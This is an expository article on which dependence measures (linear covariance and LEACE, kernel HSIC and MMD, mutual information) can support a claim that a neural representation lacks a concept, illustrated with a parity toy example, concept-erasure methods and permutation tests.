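# Which dependence measure supports a claim that a representation lacks some information

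## What it means to say that a representation lacks information

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, into a vector of numbers before it produces an output. This vector, R, is the *representation* of the input, and d is its number of coordinates. Representations usually contain more information than the task requires. A language model's representation of a biography encodes the person's gender along with the profession. Medical centres increasingly share representations of X-rays instead of the images. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that representations meant for detecting a collapsed lung also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube.

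Developers and auditors claim that a representation no longer contains gender, that a model no longer holds a hazardous fact, or that a text hides no message. We call the variable claimed to be absent the *concept*, Z, which is either 0 or 1 below. A *dependence measure* is a number computed from the representation R and Z jointly that should be zero when R carries no information about Z. The common ones are covariance, kernel measures, distance correlation and mutual information. All of them are zero when R lacks the concept, but some are also zero for certain representations that contain it.

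A few more terms recur. A *probe* is a classifier that learns to predict the concept from the representation. *Leakage* is the margin by which a probe's score exceeds what guessing without the representation achieves. *Erasure* is an edit of the representation meant to remove the concept and keep the rest. *Independence* means that the representation has the same distribution whatever the value of the concept. For every region A of the space of vectors,

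P(R in A | Z = 1) = P(R in A | Z = 0).

### Three claims, from weak to strong

Someone who says that R does not contain gender may mean only that no linear predictor can predict gender from R. A linear predictor outputs a constant plus a weighted sum of R's coordinates. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of that name, gives a precise definition: R *linearly guards* Z if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss used to train most probes, but not the number of mistakes. If 30% of the people in a dataset are women, the best constant guess under the logistic loss is a probability of 0.3 that each person is a woman. If R linearly guards gender, no linear predictor improves on that guess.

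A broader claim is that no predictor in a class V can predict Z from the representation, where V might be all polynomials of degree two or all two-layer networks of a certain width. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) express this as a requirement that usable information, the reduction in uncertainty about Z that predictors in V can achieve, fall below a small ε. The claim is stronger when V is wider, so it conveys little if the developer doesn't specify V.

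The strongest claim is that no predictor of any form can use R to forecast Z better than a constant guess. This condition, called *nonlinear guardedness*, is equivalent to independence between R and Z. If R has the same distribution for both values of Z, then seeing R leaves the odds on Z unchanged, so the constant guess is the best forecast. Conversely, if the two groups differ in how often R falls in some region A, a predictor that outputs one probability inside A and another outside it can beat the constant. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, express the condition as zero mutual information between representation and concept, and also require the edited representation to keep as much of the original as independence allows.

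These claims can differ greatly in real models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) probed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, two small open language models, for three-way parity, which is whether an odd number of three properties hold. The probes were polynomials in the scores for the three properties. They were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes stayed between 0.42 and 0.48, quadratic probes got no higher than 0.68, and cubic probes reached at least 0.999 at every layer. An auditor who tried only linear and quadratic probes would have missed most of a concept that cubic probes could recover almost without error.

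### A measure is a search for a function

Take any real-valued function f of the representation, and let p be the probability that Z = 1. Then

Cov(f(R), Z) = p(1 − p) · (E[f(R) | Z = 1] − E[f(R) | Z = 0]).

A function f(R) covaries with the concept exactly when its average differs between the two groups. R and the concept are independent exactly when no bounded f has averages that differ. To see why, suppose f is 1 inside a region A and 0 outside. Its two averages are then the two probabilities in the definition of independence. Each dependence measure amounts to a search for an f whose averages differ, and which functions the search covers depends on the measure.

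Covariance and the linear probe cover only weighted sums of coordinates. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) derives the kernel measure from this case, starting with the unit-length weight vector whose weighted sum covaries most with the concept. It then replaces the weighted sum with a function from a kernel space, a family of functions that each have a norm. The norm grows as the function varies more sharply, so holding it at 1 keeps the function smooth. The functions that expose the dependence are called *witness functions*. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the sum of the squared covariances along all the separate directions of this search.

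Smooth functions are enough, provided the kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that two different distributions never have the same average features under it. A zero then means that no witness of any kind exists. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) gives the intuition for the richest kernels, whose functions can approximate any bounded continuous function arbitrarily closely. A jagged witness therefore has a smoother approximation whose covariance with Z is still not zero, though it may be very small.

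Distance correlation, which is computed from the distances between pairs of data points, is closely related to HSIC. Its underlying quantity, distance covariance, equals four times HSIC with matching kernels. *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula* (2023) relies on this identity, which dates from 2013.

The primer describes Rényi's maximal correlation as the largest covariance between any bounded continuous function of one variable and any such function of the other. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, but according to the primer, nobody can compute it in practice because the space of functions is far too big. Mutual information is also zero exactly under independence, but it measures how much seeing R improves the best possible probability forecast of Z. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational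 Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains that training a probe raises a lower bound on mutual information. With a linear probe, this bound generally stays below the true value.

Simai and colleagues point out that HSIC with characteristic kernels is zero exactly when mutual information is zero. When they are positive, mutual information stays the same under any invertible re-encoding of R, while HSIC changes with the choice of kernel and its width. A small positive HSIC therefore does not imply that the mutual information is small.

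### Presence takes one function, absence takes all of them

If the average of even one function f(R) differs between the two groups, R depends on Z, however many other functions fail to show a difference, so one failed probe does not show that R lacks information about Z. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this point through a decade of probing research, including a 2021 experiment in which a kernel probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear probe can fail even on a representation that is linear in its underlying factors. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), this happens under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

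*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows that whether a representation appears to lack information can depend on the decoder. The simplest decoder tested, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate representation. It succeeded in 61 of 72 combinations of model and task. A version with a trained correction succeeded in one more, and a two-layer network in another five. All three decoders failed in the remaining five cases, but a different decoder might still succeed.

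Positive results need a separate check, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In the same study, the two-layer network scored 0.82 to 0.88 on object colour across all six models. But it scored 0.88 to 0.99 on a control task, which measures what the probe can learn by itself, so the colour scores are not evidence that the representations contain colour information. A probe's success shows that information is present only if the probe succeeds on inputs it has not seen and scores clearly higher than on such a control task.

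Some researchers go further and distrust nonlinear probes after any linear removal. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that model atoms and molecules. It subtracted from their representations everything that a linear regression on chemical composition could account for, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear method explained none of the variance (R² of about −0.003), while boosted decision trees explained 68% to 95% of it. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. That advice is sensible for the paper's purpose of measuring what is linearly accessible. But the trees' predictions show that the edited representations still contained information about composition.

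### Independence passes to every function of R

If R is independent of Z, then so is h(R) for any function h. Let B be any region of h's outputs. Then h(R) lands in B exactly when R lands in the set of vectors that h sends to B. R is equally likely to land in that set in both groups, so h(R) is equally likely to land in B in both groups. The function h can be the next layer, the rest of the network, a classifier that somebody trains next year, or anything computed by an attacker with unlimited computing power. The information-theoretic version of this result is the data-processing inequality, which *LEACE* uses to argue that a network's output cannot hold more information about a concept than its hidden states do.

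The guarantee covers functions whose only input is R, apart from randomness unrelated to the concept, so it does not apply to an attacker who also has the original text or a layer that the edit did not change.

Weaker claims do not carry over in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the data-processing inequality generally fails for restricted classes of predictors. If a representation guards a concept against linear yes-or-no classifiers, then under certain assumptions the output of such a classifier cannot leak the concept, but the output of a linear classifier with four classes can. Their example puts the data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that no linear model predicts the concept. A classifier that picks the quadrant with the highest linear score identifies the cluster, which reveals the concept.

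### The parity example

Adding noise to the same arrangement gives a toy representation in which the linear claim holds but independence fails. The first two coordinates, R₁ and R₂, are independent of each other, and each is +1 or −1 with probability ½. The other d − 2 coordinates are independent standard Gaussian noise. The concept is 1 when R₁ and R₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

| R₁ | R₂ | R₁R₂ | Z | Probability |
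|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | ¼ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | ¼ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | ¼ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | ¼ |

If R₁ = +1, then Z is 1 exactly when R₂ is also +1, which has probability ½. Z is also 1 with probability ½ if R₁ = −1, so R₁ alone gives no information about Z. By symmetry, neither does R₂, and the noise is independent of Z. Every coordinate, and hence every weighted sum, has mean zero in both groups, so the search over linear functions finds no dependence. Yet R₁ and R₂ together determine Z exactly, since Z = (1 + R₁R₂)/2. The mutual information is therefore one bit, the maximum for a fair binary variable.

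An ordinary network layer is enough to make the concept recoverable. Z also equals |R₁ + R₂|/2, which the layer can compute with two units that each pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The concept can then be read linearly from the layer's output.

What a linear probe can detect depends on the loss. The rule "predict 1 if R₁ + R₂ exceeds 1, otherwise 0" applies a threshold to a linear function, and it is right in three of the four rows, an accuracy of 75%. This does not contradict linear guardedness, which concerns convex losses. A probe that minimises the logistic loss has zero weights and outputs ½ for everyone. An auditor who searched directly for the most accurate linear threshold would find information that the standard linear probe does not detect.

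A real network has a similar structure. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained the gap by showing that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for that distinction reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one, so its colour depends on whether two binary variables agree. The match with the toy example is imperfect because linear probes can also tell which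 squares are empty, which is probably why they did better than chance on the original labels.

Networks sometimes compute the combination themselves. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites the observation that models commonly contain directions for the XOR of two features (whether the two differ). Where such a direction exists, a linear probe can read the concept directly. The parity example is therefore a worst case for linear tests rather than a typical one.

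### Populations and samples

Everything above concerns the population, which is the joint distribution of R and Z over all inputs. An auditor has only a sample, which can show dependence that is absent from the population or fail to show dependence that is present.

A predictor that can memorize its sample can show dependence where there is none. With even one noise coordinate, every sampled vector in the parity example is distinct, so a lookup table would reproduce the labels perfectly even if they were random. This is why Akbari and colleagues need the smoothness constraint. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would ask for clarification instead of answering, from a representation with 8,192 coordinates and only 100 examples. Such a probe fits its training data perfectly with or without a signal, so the study scored it only on held-out examples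 and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it was higher with the real labels than with any shuffled set.

A sample can also hide dependence. In the population, a class of predictors never does worse than a narrower class it contains, but with 300 examples it often does worse, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found across 72 settings. Linear probes detected bias in 69 of them, a two-layer network in 53 and a kernel classifier in 46.

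Erasure makes a sample result of zero harder to interpret, because the edit can force that result. LEACE equalises the group means on the data used to fit the edit. He and colleagues observe that a linear probe fitted to the optimum on those data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the check provides no evidence about new data. Held-out data make the check informative, though no finite sample can prove that the information is absent. Simai and colleagues therefore restrict their theorems to representations that are independent of the concept in the population, and do not promise that training on a sample will produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for the population and for a dataset, and leave open what the dataset version guarantees.

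## Linear tests: covariance and the linear probe

The simplest candidates for a witness function are weighted sums of R's coordinates. One vector covers all of them: the *cross-covariance* c, whose i-th entry is Cov(Rᵢ, Z). The covariance of any weighted sum w·R with the concept is w·c, so if c is zero, no weighted sum covaries with Z. Applying the earlier covariance formula to each coordinate gives

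c = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean representations of the groups with Z = 1 and Z = 0. Computing c takes one pass through the data and no training.

### The linear guardedness theorem

*LEACE* proves that three statements about R and Z are equivalent:

- Every coordinate of R has zero covariance with Z.
- The groups have the same mean representation.
- R linearly guards Z (no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss).

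The formula for c shows that the first two statements are equivalent. Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality. For any linear predictor b + w·R and any convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. That average prediction is b + w·m₁ in one group and b + w·m₀ in the other. If the means are equal, so are these predictions, and the predictor does no better than a constant that always outputs their shared value.

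For the converse, suppose the means differ. We only need one convex loss under which some linear predictor beats the best constant, and the logistic loss works. The best constant predictor assigns probability p to every example and has zero weights. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − Z)R] = −c, so moving the weights slightly in the direction of c lowers the loss.

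An auditor therefore has no reason to try linear probes with several losses. If the best logistic probe on the population cannot beat the best constant prediction, then c is zero, and no linear probe with any other convex loss can either. The theorem also holds for concepts with more than two classes, but for a numerical concept such as age, *LEACE* claims it only for squared error.

An older definition, from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), is based on accuracy. It counts a representation as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the concept more accurately than always guessing the majority class. The parity example satisfies the convex-loss definition but not this one, because a threshold rule predicts parity with 75% accuracy. Anyone who claims linear guardedness should say which definition they mean.

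### How LEACE works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest linear edit that makes c zero. Let μ be the mean of R, Σ its covariance matrix and W = Σ^(−1/2). The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The computation has three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by W. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two coordinates correlate.
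2. Project: remove each vector's component along Wc, which is the cross-covariance in whitened coordinates.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ to restore the original scale and correlations, then add the mean back.

For a binary concept the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Σ⁻¹c is the weight vector of the least-squares linear probe for Z. LEACE therefore scores x with that probe and moves x along the difference in means by an amount proportional to the score.

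In an example from the paper, the representation has two coordinates. R₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of Z. R₂ is R₁ + 1 if Z = 1 and R₁ − 1 if Z = 0. Then Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and c is (0, ½). The least-squares probe's score is proportional to R₂ − R₁, which identifies Z exactly.

| Original vector | Z | Whitened | After projection | LEACE output | Orthogonal projection |
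|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The last column shows the more obvious edit, an orthogonal projection that sets the second coordinate to zero. Both edits remove the concept, but the projection changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2 and LEACE by only 1. An edit x → Ax + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when Ac = 0. This condition specifies which direction A must map to zero, but not what replaces the coordinate along that direction. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with the best estimate of it that carries no linear information about Z, which here is R₁.

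In this example the edited vector is fully independent of Z, because the two groups differed only by a shift. Groups in real data usually also differ in spread or shape, and equalising the means does not remove those differences.

### Earlier methods and what LEACE changed

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the data onto the classifier's null space (the vectors that its weights map to zero), and repeats until new classifiers fail to predict the concept. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%.

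INLP tends to remove too much because each round deletes the direction of the probe's weights, Σ⁻¹c, instead of the covariance direction, c. In the example above, the least-squares probe's weights point along (−1, 1), so projecting that direction out leaves only the sum R₁ + R₂. The sum is 3 or −1 when Z = 1 and 1 or −3 when Z = 0. The group means, 1 and −1, still differ, so the concept is still linearly predictable. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension, which removes R₁ along with the concept.

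Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP does not in general find the smallest set of directions to remove. They recast erasure as a game in which a linear predictor tries to recover the concept and a projection of fixed rank tries to prevent it. Under squared error the solution is to remove c itself. For the logistic loss they found no closed form, so their method, R-LACE, alternates gradient steps for the two players. They tested it on representations of short biographies from BERT, a language model, where always guessing the majority gender is right 53.5% of the time:

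| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection along the difference in group means guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbourhoods of other words less. The theorem explains this success because c is a multiple of that difference.

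LEACE replaced the search with a formula. It ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE on the BERT data, and its edit is proven to be sufficient and as small as possible. The advantage is larger for concepts with many classes. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

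Keeping the edit small matters when researchers use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed linear part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. Researchers who used only the orthogonal projection would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

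Language model developers use much the same operation, which they call steering. To suppress a behaviour, they compute the difference between the mean representations with and without it, then subtract each vector's component along that direction. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this edit coincides with LEACE when the data have mean zero and identity covariance. On other data it still equalises the group means, but it changes the representations more than necessary. The edit supports a claim of linear guardedness, but not a stronger one.

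### Chance on the fitting data is automatic

In practice LEACE uses the means and covariances of a sample, so its guarantee holds for that sample. It makes the two group means in the sample exactly equal. The theorem, applied to the sample as if it were the whole population, then implies that the best logistic probe on those same data is constant, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This happens whether the concept was originally a strong signal, a weak one or a set of random labels. Since every dataset passes this check, passing it is not evidence about inputs outside the sample.

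He and his colleagues compared probe scores on the fitting data and on new data, using CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling. They erased one attribute at a time from the representations of four image models, for 85 attribute-task pairs. On the fitting data, the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of people who were not in the data used to fit the eraser or the probe, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the model, and nonlinear probes scored much higher.

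The small linear excess comes from estimation error. The eraser removes the estimated difference in means, which is the true difference plus noise, so the part of the noise that points in other directions stays behind. He and colleagues estimate the squared length of what remains, in whitened coordinates, as

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. The strength of the original signal does not appear in the formula, provided that the signal is large compared with the noise. If each group is Gaussian, a linear score that points exactly along the residual has an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)))), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 768 coordinates and a balanced concept, that comes to 0.89 for 1,000 examples, 0.65 for 10,000 and 0.55 for 100,000. These are rough upper limits, because a real attacker has to estimate the direction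 from data too.

An informative audit therefore needs three separate sets of data: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to score the probe. He and colleagues split their data this way, and by person, so that no person's photographs appear in more than one set. The exact guarantee is still useful to an organisation that publishes the same vectors it used to fit the eraser, because the group means in that release are equal, with no estimation error.

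The guarantee also applies only to the layer where the edit is made. The next nonlinear layer can make the concept linearly readable again, as two ordinary units do in the parity example. *LEACE* therefore edits every layer in order. It fits each edit to representations changed by the earlier edits, because edits fitted separately to the original model may fail when combined.

The guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. *Null It Out* warns that even when a dataset is guarded for gender overall, a linear classifier can still recover gender among the nurses alone.

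### Several linear outputs can reveal the concept

A log-linear model computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Ravfogel and colleagues call a representation *log-linearly guarded* if such models can extract less than ε of usable information about the concept from it. A representation that satisfies the LEACE condition is log-linearly guarded for every positive ε.

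A linear output layer on top of a guarded representation can leak the concept if something downstream uses the highest-scoring class. The scores are safe because each is a weighted sum, but choosing the maximum is a nonlinear step. The four-class classifier from the quadrant example makes this choice using the scores R₁ + R₂, −R₁ + R₂, −R₁ − R₂ and R₁ − R₂, and a second linear classifier that sees only the chosen class recovers the concept without error. Earlier work had argued that the layer of a language model that scores each possible next word must be safe because it is linear, but that argument covers only the scores.

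Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained two log-linear models together, one to assign each biography a label and the other to predict gender from that label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered the gender information almost completely on held-out data. These labels were chosen to leak gender, however, and in a separate two-class test, classifiers trained to tell professions apart leaked much less than adversarially chosen labels. The experiment therefore shows how much gender information a classifier can leak from a guarded representation, and an ordinary classifier may leak far less.

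Ravfogel and colleagues' proof that a yes-or-no classifier cannot leak the concept assumes guardedness against predictors that round their probabilities to one of two values. This condition is stronger than LEACE's, and the parity example does not meet it. The rule "answer yes if R₁ + R₂ exceeds 1" gives a yes for half of the cases with Z = 1 and none of the cases with Z = 0. A yes therefore means that Z = 1, and the answer provides 0.31 bits of information about Z on average. The two groups have the same average R₁ + R₂ (zero), as linear guardedness requires, but different rates of yes answers.

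A guarantee about decisions needs a bound on accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the concept is balanced and no linear rule is more accurate than guessing by ε or more, then the differences between the groups in any linear classifier's yes and no rates add up to at most 4ε. In the parity example, the best linear rule is more accurate than guessing by 0.25, so the bound is 1. The rule above reaches that bound, since its yes and no rates each differ by 0.5 between the groups.

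### The parity example under linear tests

Each reader below sees the same representation, in which R₁ and R₂ together determine Z.

| Reader | Result | Information about Z |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-covariance | zero vector | none detected |
| Logistic probe | probability ½ for everyone, accuracy 50% | none |
| Best linear threshold | accuracy 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Highest of four linear scores | accuracy 100% | 1 bit |

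The logistic row describes the population. A probe trained on a finite sample has small random weights, and its accuracy on new data is 50% when averaged over samples. A larger sample does not help, because the population covariance is zero.

LEACE also leaves every vector unchanged here, because c is zero and there is no direction to remove. A developer could run LEACE, correctly confirm linear guardedness on both the fitting data and new data, and release a representation that still contains the whole concept. The mistake would be to report these results as showing that the concept is absent.

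### When a linear test is enough

The first argument for linear tests is that they take little computation. The eraser needs only the means, the covariance matrix and c, which a program can update as it reads the data, without storing any representations. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that the finished edit can often be merged into the model's existing weights, so running the model takes no extra computation. Because the formula is differentiable, it can also be built into other tools. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) use it to measure how entangled two concepts are. They erase one concept with LEACE and record how much a probe's advantage over the best constant guess falls for the other.

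Linear tests are also statistically stable. The auditor estimates only d covariances for a binary concept and has no kernel width or network architecture to choose. Two auditors with the same large sample will get nearly the same answer, which is not true of neural probes trained with different settings. This makes a linear probe a good first test of any claim of absence. If it beats chance on new data by more than sampling error can explain, no further test is needed to reject the claim.

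A linear test result of zero is sufficient when everything that reads the representation is known to be linear. *Null It Out* proposes freezing a trained network, inserting the eraser before the last layer and retraining only that layer. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also advises passing linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers. A credit model whose last layer outputs one continuous score would qualify, as long as people use the score itself. Whatever weights the developer chooses for that layer, the average score will be the same in both groups, up to the estimation error of the eraser. The guarantee does not cover approvals and refusals that the lender makes by applying a cut-off to the score.

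A published representation rarely meets the condition, because its owner cannot control which models other people will train on it.

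## Kernel tests: the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The owner of a published representation needs a test that also covers nonlinear functions. One approach is to append new coordinates, computed from the old ones, and run the covariance test on the longer vector. In the parity example, appending the product R₁R₂ is enough, since its covariance with Z is ½. In general, nobody knows which functions to append, and there are too many to try all of them. A representation with 768 coordinates has about 295,000 products of two coordinates and 76 million products of three. Kernels make it possible to run the same covariance test on very large sets of functions without computing any of them individually.

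### Kernels and their features

A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a similarity score for two vectors that equals an inner product of features, φ(x)·φ(x′), for some feature map φ. With two coordinates, for example, the kernel (1 + x·x′)² has six features:

1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂.

Only the last feature reveals parity. Computing the kernel takes one inner product and one squaring for any number of coordinates, so the features need not be computed explicitly.

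The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2s²),

which has infinitely many features. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* s sets the distance over which it falls.

### HSIC and the maximum mean discrepancy

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses a kernel k on the representation R, with features φ, and a kernel l on the concept Z, with features ψ. The cross-covariance matrix of the features has entries Cov(φᵢ(R), ψⱼ(Z)), and HSIC is the sum of their squares. If both kernels are plain inner products, HSIC is the squared length of the cross-covariance c, so the linear test is a special case.

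For a binary concept we can use l(z, z′) = zz′, whose only feature is Z itself. Applying the earlier covariance formula to each feature of R then gives

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average feature vectors of the two groups. The distance ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is also the largest difference in averages that any function of norm 1 in the kernel space can show. A different kernel on the labels changes only the constant. For instance, a kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones doubles it.

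Expanding the square removes the features from the formula:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the group with Z = 1, and Y and Y′ from the group with Z = 0. MMD is large when vectors resemble members of their own group more than members of the other group.

The central theorem is that HSIC is zero exactly when R and Z are independent, provided both kernels are characteristic. For a binary concept, this follows because zero HSIC implies zero MMD, and with a characteristic kernel MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*).

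The quadratic kernel above is not characteristic, because its average features depend only on means, variances and covariances. When the concept is the parity of three independent random signs, these are the same in both groups, so HSIC with this kernel is zero even though the three signs determine the concept.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and the reason comes from Bochner's theorem, which *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2016) uses to speed up HSIC. According to the theorem, a continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ is a mixture of waves. The Gaussian kernel is the average of cos(w·(x − x′)) over frequency vectors w drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/s. It follows that

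MMD² = E |f₁(w) − f₀(w)|²,

where f₁(w) and f₀(w) are the two groups' averages of the wave exp(iw·R). The normal distribution gives weight to every frequency, so MMD can be zero only if the groups agree on every wave. Those averages together determine a distribution completely.

### The parity example under a Gaussian kernel

Let d = 2, so that there are no noise coordinates. The group with Z = 1 consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the group with Z = 0 consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two independent draws from the same group coincide half the time and otherwise lie at a squared distance of 8. Draws from different groups always lie at a squared distance of 4. Writing a for exp(−2/s²), the average similarity is (1 + a²)/2 within a group and a between groups, so

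MMD² = (1 + a²) − 2a = (1 − exp(−2/s²))².

This is about 0.75 at s = 1 and 0.0004 at s = 10. HSIC is one sixteenth of these values, since p = ½. The representation determines the concept exactly in both cases.

The difference comes from how the Gaussian kernel weights its features. On these four points it has four features: a constant, R₁ and R₂ each multiplied by √(1 − a²)/2, and R₁R₂ multiplied by (1 − a)/2. Only the R₁R₂ feature has a different average in the two groups, and its squared weight is 76% of R₁'s at s = 1 but only 1% at s = 10. A wide Gaussian kernel is therefore nearly linear, and a linear test cannot detect parity.

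### The estimator and the permutation test

Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, give two common estimators of HSIC from n examples. The simpler one is

trace(KHLH) / n².

- K is the n × n matrix of similarities between representations, with entries k(rᵢ, rⱼ).
- L is the n × n matrix of similarities between concept values, with entries l(zᵢ, zⱼ).
- H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column of a matrix sum to zero.

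The trace multiplies the centred similarity of two examples' representations by the centred similarity of their concept values, and sums this product over all pairs of examples. It is large if examples with similar representations tend to have similar concept values.

This estimate is a squared length, so it is never negative, and in a finite sample it is almost always above zero even under independence. Xu and colleagues' other estimator corrects this bias and can come out negative. With either one, an auditor has to know how large a value chance alone would produce. In 2007, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, supplied the missing threshold. One of their two methods is a permutation test:

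1. Compute the estimate on the real data.
2. Shuffle the concept labels among the examples, which breaks any link with the representations, and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times, for example 200.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value. Report dependence if it is at most 0.05.

The added 1 counts the original order as one of the arrangements. Xu and colleagues note that the test needs this to maintain its stated rate of false alarms, which then holds at any sample size. When auditing an erased representation, this guarantee also requires examples that the developer did not use to fit the edit. An edit fitted to the real labels lowers the value computed with those labels but not the values computed with shuffled labels, so the test would detect dependence too rarely.

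In the parity example, if s = 1 and the sample contains each of the four points once, the estimate is 0.047. There are six ways to assign two labels of 1 to four points. Two of them give the parity pattern or its reverse, with the same estimate. In the other four, the label is determined by the sign of R₁ or R₂ alone, and the estimate is 0.061. Every arrangement therefore gives an estimate at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 1. With two copies of each point, only 6 of 70 arrangements do (p = 0.09), and with three copies, 6 of 924 do (p = 0.006). The test can therefore detect this dependence with twelve examples, whereas a logistic probe could not detect it with any number.

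Gretton and colleagues' second method avoids shuffling by fitting a gamma distribution to the values expected under independence. They compared it with the permutation test on pairs of random vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated. The two methods performed identically, but the permutation test took about 100 times as long. Another test, which divides the space into cells and counts the examples in each, never detected dependence between four-dimensional vectors, even with 2,048 examples. The kernel tests generally did well when the dependence was strong.

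### Choosing the bandwidth

An auditor can conclude little from the size of HSIC without knowing the kernel, its bandwidth and the scale of the data. Dividing every coordinate by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the bandwidth s by 10. If a developer shrank the parity representation this way and measured it with s = 1 before and after, MMD² would drop from 0.75 to 0.0004, although the edit removed no information. Akbari and colleagues train a network to lower HSIC with one variable and raise it with others, and they normalise the representations so that the network cannot inflate HSIC by rescaling.

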